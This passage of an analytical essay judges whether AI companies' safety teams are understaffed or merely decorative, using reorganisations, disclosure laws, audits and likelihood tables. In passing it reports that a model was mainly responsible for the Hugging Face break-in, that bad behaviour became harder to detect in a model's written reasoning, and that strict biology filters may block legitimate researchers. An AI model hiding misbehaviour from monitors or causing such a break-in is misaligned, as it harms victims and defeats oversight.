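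People may also leave because of burnout. Believing that the stakes are enormous doesn't give anyone more energy, and may well make it harder to go home at night. If Robinson's colleagues worked at a sprint for years, some may leave because they are exhausted, which points to an understaffed team. Others may leave for good offers, since the people best able to judge a safety team tend to be the ones competitors most want to hire.

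Others leave on principle. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies. Someone who follows that advice may think their team is well funded and influential but still not want to help a company build something so dangerous. Coxon's reasons were like this.

The argument that the work is futile also leaves out the people who stay. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, yet he still works at Anthropic. Brundage thought no leading lab was ready for AGI, but he encouraged people to join OpenAI as long as they took their effect on its culture seriously. If one believer leaving shows that the work is futile, another believer staying should show that it isn't.

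A weaker version of Salib's argument holds. A resignation is good evidence of futility when the person gives up a lot, has nowhere better to do the same work, and describes findings that the company repeatedly ignored. None of the six resignations here clearly meets all three conditions. Leike's comes closest to meeting the third, since he complained about compute and priorities, but he had somewhere else to do the work.

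Bengio's appeal makes the test harder to apply because safety staff are now more likely to resign from every kind of team, including the ones that work. A resignation without a specific complaint is therefore even weaker evidence about the team than it was in 2024.

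## Trace what happened to a team after a reorganisation

When the head of a safety team resigns, the company may break up the team, as OpenAI did in 2024 with the teams of Jan Leike and Miles Brundage. The breakup by itself proves little, because the work may stop, continue elsewhere or even improve. A company might move five testers into the group that trains its models, where they see each new model a month earlier. Or it might give them unrelated jobs and leave nobody to run the tests.

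In July 2026, Gizmodo offered a generous reading of OpenAI's many reorganisations, which is that the industry is immature and the points where it needs safety work may keep moving. The less generous reading is that OpenAI was cutting safety checks to ship products faster, though Gizmodo noted no direct evidence of this. An observer can look for such evidence by checking who took over each of the team's tasks.

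### How to trace the work

1. List what the team did before the change, using its launch announcement, job adverts, papers and the company's safety framework. Write down tasks ("test whether new models can help someone make a biological weapon") and not themes ("biosecurity").
2. For each task, find the new owner, the staff assigned to it, their reporting line and the latest public output, such as a paper or a set of test results.
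3. Do it again six months later.

If the old team had any power over releases, it is worth checking whether the new owner has it too. It also helps to save copies of the web pages, because companies edit them.

The second check matters because papers that appear soon after a reorganisation mostly contain the old team's work, and because new owners can leave too. According to *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, John Schulman led OpenAI's alignment work after the company disbanded Leike's team in May 2024, but he had gone to Anthropic by August. Someone who checked only in June would have recorded a senior owner with an excellent reputation.

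A task may continue without producing anything visible to outsiders. Suppose an observer thinks a task is equally likely to have stopped or continued, and that a continuing task has a 60% chance of producing something public within six months. If nothing appears in that time, the probability that the task has stopped rises from 50% to 71% (1 / 1.4). At a secretive company, where the chance of public output might be 20%, it rises only to 56% (1 / 1.8). So "owner unknown" and "no owner" should be separate entries, and "no owner" needs confirmation from the company or from someone who did the work.

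### Superalignment, May 2024

OpenAI's Superalignment team came out of a reorganisation. After the company's head of trust and safety, Dave Willner, stepped down in July 2023, OpenAI gave up looking for a successor and replaced his division with three teams, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023). Safety Systems would work on releasing models safely, Preparedness would assess their dangers, and Superalignment would work on AI that surpasses people.

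Superalignment's main plan was to build an automated researcher that could do alignment work. That plan has a successor, since the projects OpenAI listed for the Future of Life Institute in 2026 included automating alignment research. An undated OpenAI job advert, *Researcher, Misalignment Research*, describes a new team that would study the risks of misaligned AGI "far in advance of when they can pose harm". This covers only part of Superalignment's task, which was also to find solutions to those risks.

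The best evidence about the rest comes from Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* reports his testimony in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Kolter described separate groups for safety systems, preparedness, alignment, model policy and investigations. He said others were now doing some of the research that Superalignment and Brundage's team used to do. A statement in court deserves more weight than one to the press, but "some" could mean most of the research or very little of it.

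### AGI Readiness, October 2024

Brundage's farewell message to colleagues, reproduced in Obsolete's *OpenAI is nothing without its people*, is unusually useful because it describes where staff and projects would go. The economic research team, until recently part of AGI Readiness, would move under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Some projects would go to Mission Alignment, a new team that Joshua Achiam was building. The remaining staff would go to other teams, though Fortune (2024) noted that Brundage didn't specify how OpenAI was redeploying them.

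The economic research is easy to trace because it moved as a unit to a named executive, who may well have had more influence than its previous manager. The projects that went to Achiam are harder to trace because his team lasted only 16 months.

### Mission Alignment, February 2026

OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment in early 2026 and moved its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. A spokesperson called this a routine reorganisation and said the staff were doing similar work in their new roles, but couldn't say where (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). Achiam became "chief futurist", with the physicist Jason Pruet as a collaborator, but it was unclear whether Achiam would have a team. He announced in July that he was leaving.

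Any project that passed from Brundage to Achiam has thus lost two owners in under two years, and its present owner is unknown.

It is hard to establish what Mission Alignment did. Platformer says its purpose was to promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Data Phoenix adds that the team was supposed to keep the company's internal operations consistent with that mission. Ropek treats it as OpenAI's main alignment unit and quotes an advert for the company's Alignment team. The Next Web calls it Superalignment's successor.

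Ropek and The Next Web were probably misled by the name. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, identifies Mia Glaese as head of alignment in July, five months after OpenAI supposedly closed its alignment unit. The company seems to have had two teams with similar names and closed the smaller one, Mission Alignment. That is much less alarming than closing the team that trains models to behave as intended. If Mission Alignment mostly explained the company's purpose to staff and the public, it was barely a safety team.

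### The merger under Mia Glaese, July 2026

The July merger is the easiest of these changes to trace because OpenAI named the new managers at once. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Glaese reports to the research chief, Mark Chen, according to AI Datum Point's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. By mid-August OpenAI was calling Jain "our head of safety", without the "interim".

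Chen also told Zeff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Outsiders can check whether he keeps that promise.

OpenAI's September safety overview for GPT-6 Astra contains one early sign that this is happening. It mentions an alignment evaluation that can block a model before the company uses it internally, well before a public launch. But OpenAI presented the evaluation as part of its response to Astra's hacking ability, so the company might have added it even without the merger.

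In August, Axios cited a WIRED report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation. Confusion in the first weeks is normal and is weak evidence of how the merged organisation will work. January 2027 would be a reasonable time for the second check.

Some tasks also need tracing because the people who did them have left. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni describe the jobs they held until OpenAI dismissed them. Wang helped lead the programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Korbak and Balesni worked on whether people can still detect bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI had reported in September that this was harder with GPT-6 Astra than with its predecessor, and Korbak had been investigating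 why. Somebody else now has to finish that investigation, whatever the reasons for the dismissals.

Jobs held by a single person are the most fragile. Chloé Bakalar, who left in August after less than a year, was OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*. Her work has stopped unless the company has replaced her or reassigned it.

### Is there still a Preparedness team?

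In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and spread its responsibilities among existing teams. Several outlets repeated the story. OpenAI then told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain.

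In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for its original article and wrote that it understood the only change to be that Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web updated its own article on August 18.

The two accounts agree on quite a lot:

- The work continues, and nobody appears to have lost a job over the change.
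- Biological and cyber risks have separate leaders.
- Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic in February, no longer runs Preparedness. He has stayed at the company to work on AI that improves itself.

The newspaper and OpenAI disagree about whether these leaders and their staff still form one team. If the biology and cyber specialists sit with different groups but meet every Monday, the paper could fairly call the team disbanded, and OpenAI could fairly say it still exists.

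In an undated advert, *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, OpenAI tells applicants that they will work with "Bio and Cyber Leads". If the advert predates the change, OpenAI already had separate leaders for these subjects, which supports its claim that little has changed. But CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying the restructuring would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". That sounds like a bigger change than one person moving jobs, although he may have been describing the July merger.

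Job adverts list a team's tasks, but they can't prove what happened to it after a reorganisation, because companies often leave outdated adverts up. OpenAI's advert for *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* lists three tasks for the Preparedness team: measuring what models can do, keeping safeguards adequate, and coordinating the work by maintaining the *Preparedness Framework*.

Measurement continued after the reported disbanding. About a week later, OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which warned about Astra's hacking ability. Work on safeguards also continued, with stricter isolation for Astra and wider monitoring. Much of the August testing may have begun before the change, so these results are better evidence that the work continued through the summer than that the new arrangement is good.

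The coordination work is harder to trace. The threat modeler was supposed to compare dangers across every subject and act as a "central node" between technical and policy staff. When a company divides the work by subject, this is the part most likely to end up with no owner. OpenAI's cyber specialists can judge whether a model's hacking ability is dangerous without considering whether the next safeguard should address hacking or biology.

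In August, OpenAI promised to revise the *Preparedness Framework* but didn't say who would write the new version. Jain may be doing it herself, and her title gives her the authority, but she also runs the rest of safety systems. Preparedness used to have its own head for this work.

### The tasks with and without an owner

The table covers the main tasks from OpenAI's dissolved, merged or disputed teams.

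| Task | Earlier owner | Current owner | Latest public sign | Traced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automating alignment research | Superalignment | A project within OpenAI's safety work | Mid-2026 list of projects | Partly |
| Studying the risks of misaligned AGI | Superalignment | Misalignment research team | Undated job advert | Partly |
| Economic research | AGI Readiness | Chief economist, as of 2024 | Brundage's 2024 message | Yes, to 2024 |
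| Advice on readiness for AGI | AGI Readiness, perhaps then Mission Alignment | Unknown | Brundage's 2024 message | No |
| Keeping operations consistent with the mission | Mission Alignment | Unknown | Spokesperson's assurance, February 2026 | No |
| Testing for hacking ability | Preparedness | Cyber leader under Jain | Astra's classification, September 2026 | Yes |
| Testing for biological and chemical risks | Preparedness | Biological and chemical leader under Jain | OpenAI's statement, August 2026 | Yes, but not its output |
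| Maintaining the *Preparedness Framework* | Preparedness | Unknown, possibly Jain | Promised revision, August 2026 | No |

Few staffing figures are public for these tasks. OpenAI has named leaders for several of them without saying how many people work on each one, so a task with an owner may still be badly understaffed.

We can trace most of the technical tasks but few of those that involved advising or questioning the company as a whole. That would fit a company that wants test results more than advice, but we would expect something like it even if OpenAI had kept all the work going, because test results appear in system cards and advice to executives is usually confidential.

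### Microsoft, Meta and Google

Three older reorganisations have had time to play out.

In March 2023, Microsoft laid off the last seven or so members of its ethics and society team, having moved most of the roughly 30-person team elsewhere the previous autumn. The team's job was to help designers and engineers apply Microsoft's AI principles to products. Microsoft said it remained committed to responsible AI and pointed to its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules, and to staff within product teams. The office survived and has published yearly reports since 2024. But its job had always been to write rules, so its survival doesn't show that anyone took over advising designers, and outsiders have little way to find out.

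Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the staff to the group building generative AI products. Google split up its Responsible Innovation team, which reviewed new projects against the company's AI principles, in early 2024. Both companies argued that this work was better spread throughout the company than kept in a separate team, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024).

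By July 2026 Meta again had teams dedicated to safety, it told the Future of Life Institute. Meta evidently came to think that spreading the work around was not enough, at least for severe risks. Fairness is a different task, so the new teams are not evidence of what happened to the old team's work on it.

In February 2025, after its reviewers had changed, Google rewrote its AI principles and dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons. Even if a new owner had taken over every review, that owner would now be applying a looser standard, so it is worth tracing the team's rules as well as its tasks.

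Musk's answer in February 2026 that safety was everyone's job at xAI leaves observers with no specific person to look up six months later. Companies that actually share safety work among their staff can still name the person responsible for each test.

Much less is public about recent reorganisations at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic moved product engineers to security in 2026, which added to the security staff rather than dispersing it. Observers can use the teams that Anthropic and Meta named in July 2026 as a baseline for each company's next reorganisation. For Google DeepMind, they would have to build their own list from its papers and safety framework before anything changes.

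### What each pattern suggests

The table assumes that six months have passed.

| Pattern | What it favours | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The merged team has more people and sees models earlier | Real influence, and a shortage that is easing | The extra people may have only changed titles |
| Each task has an owner, but one person owns several | Understaffed | A company can also overload people whose findings it ignores |
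| A task that could delay releases has no owner | Decorative | The owner may exist but be unknown to outsiders |
| The leader gets a grand title and no staff | Decorative, weakly | The leader may have asked for the job |
| The work continues, but the power to object doesn't move with it | Decorative | The old team may never have used that power |
| The same people do the same work under a new name | Neither | |

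Achiam's new job is the clearest example of a title that may have come without staff. But Mission Alignment probably didn't test models or advise on releases, so the episode is weak evidence about whether OpenAI listens to the people who do.

But whatever OpenAI did to the Preparedness team at the end of July, the kind of testing it did led to a warning about Astra within days, and the company slowed the model down. That makes it hard to believe OpenAI broke up the team to silence it, although the Hugging Face break-in had made any company in its position more cautious.

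The most useful thing to look for in the January 2027 check will be the revised *Preparedness Framework*. If OpenAI publishes it, names the person responsible for maintaining it and keeps the commitment to halt development of a model that lacks adequate safeguards, someone has probably taken over the coordination work. If the framework is still awaiting revision and nobody outside OpenAI can tell who is responsible for revising it, the Financial Times will have been right on the most important point.

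## Use disclosure rules, outside inspections and direct questions

Outsiders can't tell who now maintains OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, but plenty of people inside the company probably know. Much of the other missing evidence about safety teams is probably known inside companies too. A law may force a company to disclose it, an inspector may be able to look it up, or someone may answer if asked.

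### What companies have to disclose

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable AI models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from an American think tank, argues for starting with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. California's law took effect in January 2026 and Illinois's starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Neither California nor New York makes a company reveal how many people work on safety or what it spends on them.

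The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) puts its main duties on companies that train very large models and had revenue above $500 million the year before. Under the law, each of them must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house, and the "internal governance practices" that make sure this happens. With every new model, the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part, which it can do in a system card.

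A company could satisfy these rules by describing its safety committee, without revealing when anyone last took the committee's advice.

The duty to comply matters more. A company that broke its own framework used to risk little except bad press, but California's attorney general can now seek up to $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.001% of Anthropic's cash. Still, a safety researcher who objects to a launch may now be able to argue that it would be illegal, which is harder to dismiss than an argument that it would be unwise.

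The duty could also backfire. If the state can fine a company for breaking its promises, the company has a reason to promise less, for example by writing "may" instead of "will". SB 53 does require companies to publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days, and those justifications are worth reading.

Some of the most interesting information goes only to the state. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The public has no right to see these summaries, which could cover models like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Companies must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days. The form covers the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The law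 doesn't require the form to include whether safety staff had given a warning.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the act borrows California's language on frameworks and release reports, but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also register with a new state office. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists what they must provide, including business names, addresses, contact details and major owners (for private companies, those with a 5% stake). Developers don't have to tell the office who runs their safety team.

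However, the act lets the new office consider further reporting requirements, so it could probably ask for the number of testers and the days they had with each model without another law. The office would need enough staff to do this, and it made its first full-time hire only in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). In November, New York's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

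The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to covering resources. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Gomez and colleagues explain that Commitment 8 requires a signatory to document who is responsible for assessing whether it manages severe risks adequately. The results go to the board or an equivalent body. The commitment also calls for the people responsible for these risks to have appropriate staff, money and computing power. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety chapter.

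| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety governance** | Publish the practices that put the framework into effect | The same, "in detail" | Document who is responsible for what |
| **Staff and budget** | Nothing | Nothing yet, but the state office could add it | Provide appropriate resources, with no duty to publish figures |
| **Force** | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | Voluntary, but the EU can fine companies under the AI Act |
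| **Who sees the answer** | The public sees frameworks and release reports, and the state sees internal-use summaries | The same, plus a public list of registered companies | Mainly the EU's AI Office, with summaries for the public in some cases |
| **Informative so far?** | Slightly | Too early to tell | Outsiders can't judge |

No filing under these rules appears to have revealed the size or budget of a safety team. On release decisions, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to the company's older rules, so it adds nothing about how often executives listen to safety staff. The better facts came from outside these filings, when Anthropic voluntarily published its 6% compute figure and Zico Kolter described OpenAI's safety groups in court testimony.

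### Protection for staff who report a danger

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which should cover much of a safety team. A company can't punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers, or a colleague in a similar role who has the authority to investigate. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

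Journalists and outside research groups are not on that list. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had allegedly shared information with an outside AI safety organisation, so this part of the law would probably not have protected them, even if the information was alarming.

The threshold is also high. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A tester who got four days with a model instead of fifteen would struggle to show a specific danger on that scale. But if the company's framework promised fifteen days, the tester could report a breach of the framework. Precise promises about resources therefore help staff as well as outside observers.

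Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the person who made the report every month, and share reports and responses every quarter with officers and directors, except anyone the report accuses. This gives a safety researcher a route to the board that doesn't depend on the chief executive's goodwill.

We can learn little from the number of employee reports, as with formal objections, unless we also know how many led to a change. Starting in 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual summary of the employee reports the office reviews, but the summary will be anonymised and aggregated, so it probably won't identify companies. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

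### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft is not among them. The accord describes four layers of control:

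1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board hears from all of them.

The design is sensible and looks a lot like the Three Lines Model from finance. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the White House's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

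The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. These are the commitments that the White House then announced, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, which names xAI's parent company, SpaceX, in place of xAI:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
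| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Companies face no penalty under the accord for missing a deadline (Faisal 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so a company could hire an auditor on December 31 and still have no completed audit a year later.

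### Why a promised team may be decorative

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the companies promised in September to "empower an internal team" to make sure that controls work and that someone fixes any problems. By December, they only have to "form" one. The September promise still stands, but it has no deadline. A company can show that a team exists with a press release, but showing that it has power takes much longer, because the team has to object to something the company wants to do.

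The accord also fits Lauren Edelman's account of laws that invite symbolic compliance, because its terms are vague, it concerns procedures, and nobody enforces it.

The companies had four weeks from the December meeting to form their teams, so most of the members will probably come from other jobs. A company that moves eight testers into its new monitoring team has eight fewer people testing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta already employ people who do some of this work, so they could meet the deadline by renaming a group. A real team would be a bigger change for xAI, which had at most three dedicated safety staff in early 2026.

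Nearly every company will be able to announce a team by the deadline, whether or not it intends to listen to that team, so the likelihood ratio for such an announcement is close to 1.

The promise still has some value. The team may gain influence if an auditor and a board committee keep asking what it found. The company can also make the promise enforceable by writing the team and its powers into its safety framework. California could then fine the company for breaking the promise, and the company would have to justify removing it from the framework. Observers can easily check in early 2027 which of the six have done this.

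### What to record at the start

It will be much easier to judge these teams in 2028 if someone writes down what they looked like in January 2027.

| Record now | What a later check can show |
|---|---|
| The exact wording of the announcement | Whether the company has narrowed the team's task |
| The team's head, and who that person reports to | Whether the team has moved closer to the board or further away |
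| Full-time staff, and how many came from other safety teams | Whether the company added people or only moved them |
| Budget and compute, and who can cut them | Whether the resources arrived and lasted |
| Which models and records the team can see, and when | Whether it checks internal models or only public releases |
| Whether it can stop a training run or a release, or can only report | Whether its authority has grown or shrunk |
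| The auditor's name, task, fee arrangement and finishing date | Whether an audit took place and covered decisions as well as models |

Where the company gives no answer, write "unknown" and the date.

Useful questions after a year are how many of the team's findings called for a change, how many led to one, and how much time or money each change took. Suppose a team reported 20 problems and the company fixed 18, leaving the only two whose fixes would have delayed a launch. Despite the high fix rate, the company took the team's advice only when doing so wouldn't delay a launch.

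### What an inspector could find out

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts check AI companies' safety claims using confidential information. It recommends auditing the whole organisation, because tests of a single model can miss risks that come from how the company works. Auditors would see records of compute allocation and governance, and interview staff.

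Outsiders usually lack those facts. The table lists ways an inspector could use this kind of access to judge a safety team.

| What outsiders can't tell | What an inspector could examine |
|---|---|
| Whether product teams got the chips that the safety team was refused | Every team's requests and allocations |
| How many objections the company quietly accepted | The full list of objections and their outcomes |
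| Whether warnings became milder on their way up | Each draft, from the tester's notes to the chief executive's summary |
| Whether staff have stopped objecting | Private interviews, including with people who left the team |
| Whether a safety finding caused a delay | Messages and minutes from before the decision |

Even a small sample can be informative. Suppose an inspector finds that the company received six warnings to delay in the past year and went ahead on schedule every time. If it normally acted on half of such warnings, and the cases were independent, the chance of it going ahead all six times would be 1 in 64 (0.5^6). An outsider who heard about only one of the six would learn very little.

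How far you can trust an audit depends on how much access the auditors had. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all the most capable AI systems. At level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors rely less on what the company says and look more broadly at risks across the organisation. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible.

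Gomez and colleagues make a related distinction between structural information, such as policies and organisation charts, and operational information, such as staff interviews and incident records. A company can easily hand over structural information, but an auditor who sees nothing else will learn little more about a team's influence than a careful reader of the safety framework. Operational information is much better for telling whether a team is decorative.

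Audits can be decorative too. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". They want auditors to disclose their financial ties to the company, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work on standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR and Apollo Research, which already test models for AI companies and could gain from more demand for audits. The proposal is still reasonable, but an executive who settles a dispute in a conversation may leave no record for anyone to audit.

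Outside reviews can already lead to changes: METR's October 2026 review found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI then widened its coverage.

### Evaluators inside the company

Another proposal is to place outside evaluators inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, included this idea in the legislation for leading AI companies that he outlined in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026.

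An evaluator who works in the building can attend launch meetings, while a visiting auditor has to reconstruct decisions from records written by people who may have expected an audit. Before each meeting, the evaluator could write down what the safety staff want, then compare that with what the company does. After ten launches, they would know far more about the team's influence than anyone could learn from its published reports.

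But evaluators who work with a company's staff every day may come to share their views or hope for a job there. Rotating evaluators regularly would help. They also need the right to report to someone outside the company, or the company can ignore their advice too.

### Ten questions to ask

Most people will never get to inspect an AI company, but some can question its staff. Questions about particular events work best, because "Does the company take safety seriously?" invites a long, general answer. Job applicants are unusually well placed to ask, since the company wants to hire and they can put the same question to the team's head and to a junior tester. Regulators may be able to ask for supporting documents, and investors can ask for figures that share prospectuses leave out.

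A refusal to answer is weak evidence, because staff may have signed confidentiality agreements. The answers below are invented. A team with enough resources and influence would give answers like those in the "understaffed" column, but without the shortages.

| Question | Answer that favours "understaffed" | Answer that favours "decorative" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. When did your objection last change a release date? | "In May. They gave us nine more days, and we needed twenty." | "It has never come to that." |
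| 2. How many of your findings called for a change last year, and how many led to one? | "Fourteen, and eleven did. We would have found more with more people." | "We ran 600 tests." |
| 3. What didn't you have time to test before the last release? | "Two of the biology tests, so the company limited access until we finished." | "Quite a lot, but the date was fixed." |
| 4. What happened to your last request for compute? | "We got half. The product teams had theirs cut too." | "They refused it, and the product teams got more that week." |
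| 5. When do you first see a new model? | "During training, but only two of us have time to look." | "After marketing has set the launch date." |
| 6. Who decides if you and the head of product disagree, and who hears about it? | "The chief executive. The board heard about the last dispute within a day." | "We always reach a consensus." |
| 7. Who can edit your report before the decision-maker reads it? | "Nobody, but we wrote the last one overnight." | "Product and communications both go through it first." |
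| 8. If you could hire one person, which past decision might have gone differently? | "The March release. With another cyber tester, we would have caught the flaw in time." | "None that I can think of, but we could publish more." |
| 9. What happened to the last person who pushed hard for a delay? | "She got some of it. She still runs testing and badly needs a deputy." | "He no longer comes to launch meetings." |
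| 10. What will your outside auditor be allowed to see? | "Anything they ask for, if we can find someone to collect the records." | "Our policies and the organisation chart." |

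## Combine the evidence in three cases

The three tables below start from even odds and multiply them by one likelihood ratio per row. A ratio above 1 favours "understaffed" and a ratio below 1 favours "decorative". Evidence that rests on the same event, such as a team leader's resignation and the breakup that followed it, shares a row to avoid double counting.

All the ratios are judgements, so each table also shows what a friendlier and a harsher reader might choose. The friendlier reader gives the company the benefit of the doubt wherever the facts allow it, and the harsher reader never does.

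A result above 50% means that the team probably has some influence over decisions, not that it is short of resources.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023–24

| Evidence | Ratio | Friendlier | Harsher | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff against workload | 1 | 1 | 1 | About 25 people had an enormous task, which fits both explanations |
| Compute | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.15 | Executives knew about the shortfall and kept refusing requests |
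| Formal authority | 1 | 1 | 1 | The team had no known power over releases, which is normal for a research team |
| Authority used | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | No known decision changed because of its findings |
| Departures and breakup | 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 | Its leaders left, one of them over priorities, and only part of the work is traceable |
| **All rows multiplied** | **0.17** | **0.70** | **0.045** | |
| **Probability of "understaffed"** | **14%** | **41%** | **4%** | |

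The compute row matters most. Its ratio is 0.3 (0.15 / 0.50), based on the assumption that 15% of companies with understaffed teams and 50% of companies with decorative teams would knowingly refuse for ten months to provide the compute they had promised. This row also includes Jan Leike's public complaint about compute, and the departures row covers only his disagreement with the leadership about priorities.

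The value in the fourth row is close to 1 because the team studied future systems and lasted less than a year. Even an influential team might have found no reason to change a release in that time.

All three readers end below 50%, so the team was probably decorative, whatever OpenAI's executives intended. Its clearest benefit to the company seems to have been in recruiting and retaining staff.

We don't know how often OpenAI refused its other teams' requests for chips. If it refused them as often as the safety team's, the compute ratio would rise to about 1 and the probability of "understaffed" to 36%.

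### OpenAI's safety organisation, July to December 2026

| Evidence | Ratio | Friendlier | Harsher | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff against workload | 1 | 1 | 1 | Perhaps 200 people faced faster releases, which fits both explanations |
| Formal authority | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1 | The board can reverse a release, but the leadership appoints the safety advisers |
| Authority used, and compute | 2.5 | 4 | 1.3 | OpenAI paused training twice, cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and moved compute to safety, all after the break-in |
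| Warnings overruled, or rules read in the company's favour | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Executives rejected two employees' security warnings before the break-in |
| Departures | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.7 | David Robinson described overload, but the reasons for three dismissals are in dispute |
| Fate after reorganisation | 1 | 1.3 | 0.8 | Testing has named managers, but the safety framework has no known owner |
| **All rows multiplied** | **1.9** | **7.9** | **0.36** | |
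| **Probability of "understaffed"** | **65%** | **89%** | **27%** | |

The third row combines four decisions because the same leaders made them within about three months of the Hugging Face break-in. An observer who gave each decision its own ratio of 2.5 would count the company's alarm four times and end at 97%.

The employees' warnings came before July, but they concern the same executives and the same kind of decision, so leaving them out would make the company look better than the full evidence does.

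Sympathetic and critical readers disagree mainly about how much of this the scandal explains. Both positions are reasonable, so the table supports at most a leaning towards "understaffed".

### What Anthropic's safety findings changed

Anthropic's safety work has visibly changed its products in at least two ways. In April, the company kept Claude Mythos Preview from general sale because of the model's hacking ability. It also built unusually strict filters for biology.

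The filters are the clearer example because there is a test, a result and a change. In October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in reply to a critic that the company had strong biological safeguards because of "concerning results" in its uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply.

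Amodei lists this filter among the choices that cost Anthropic a lot commercially, although filters usually cost a company little. Mowshowitz agrees that the items on Amodei's list had a substantial cost, and he calls the filtering "crazy aggressive". It probably blocks some legitimate biologists too. However, Amodei was defending his company, and he gave no figure for lost sales.

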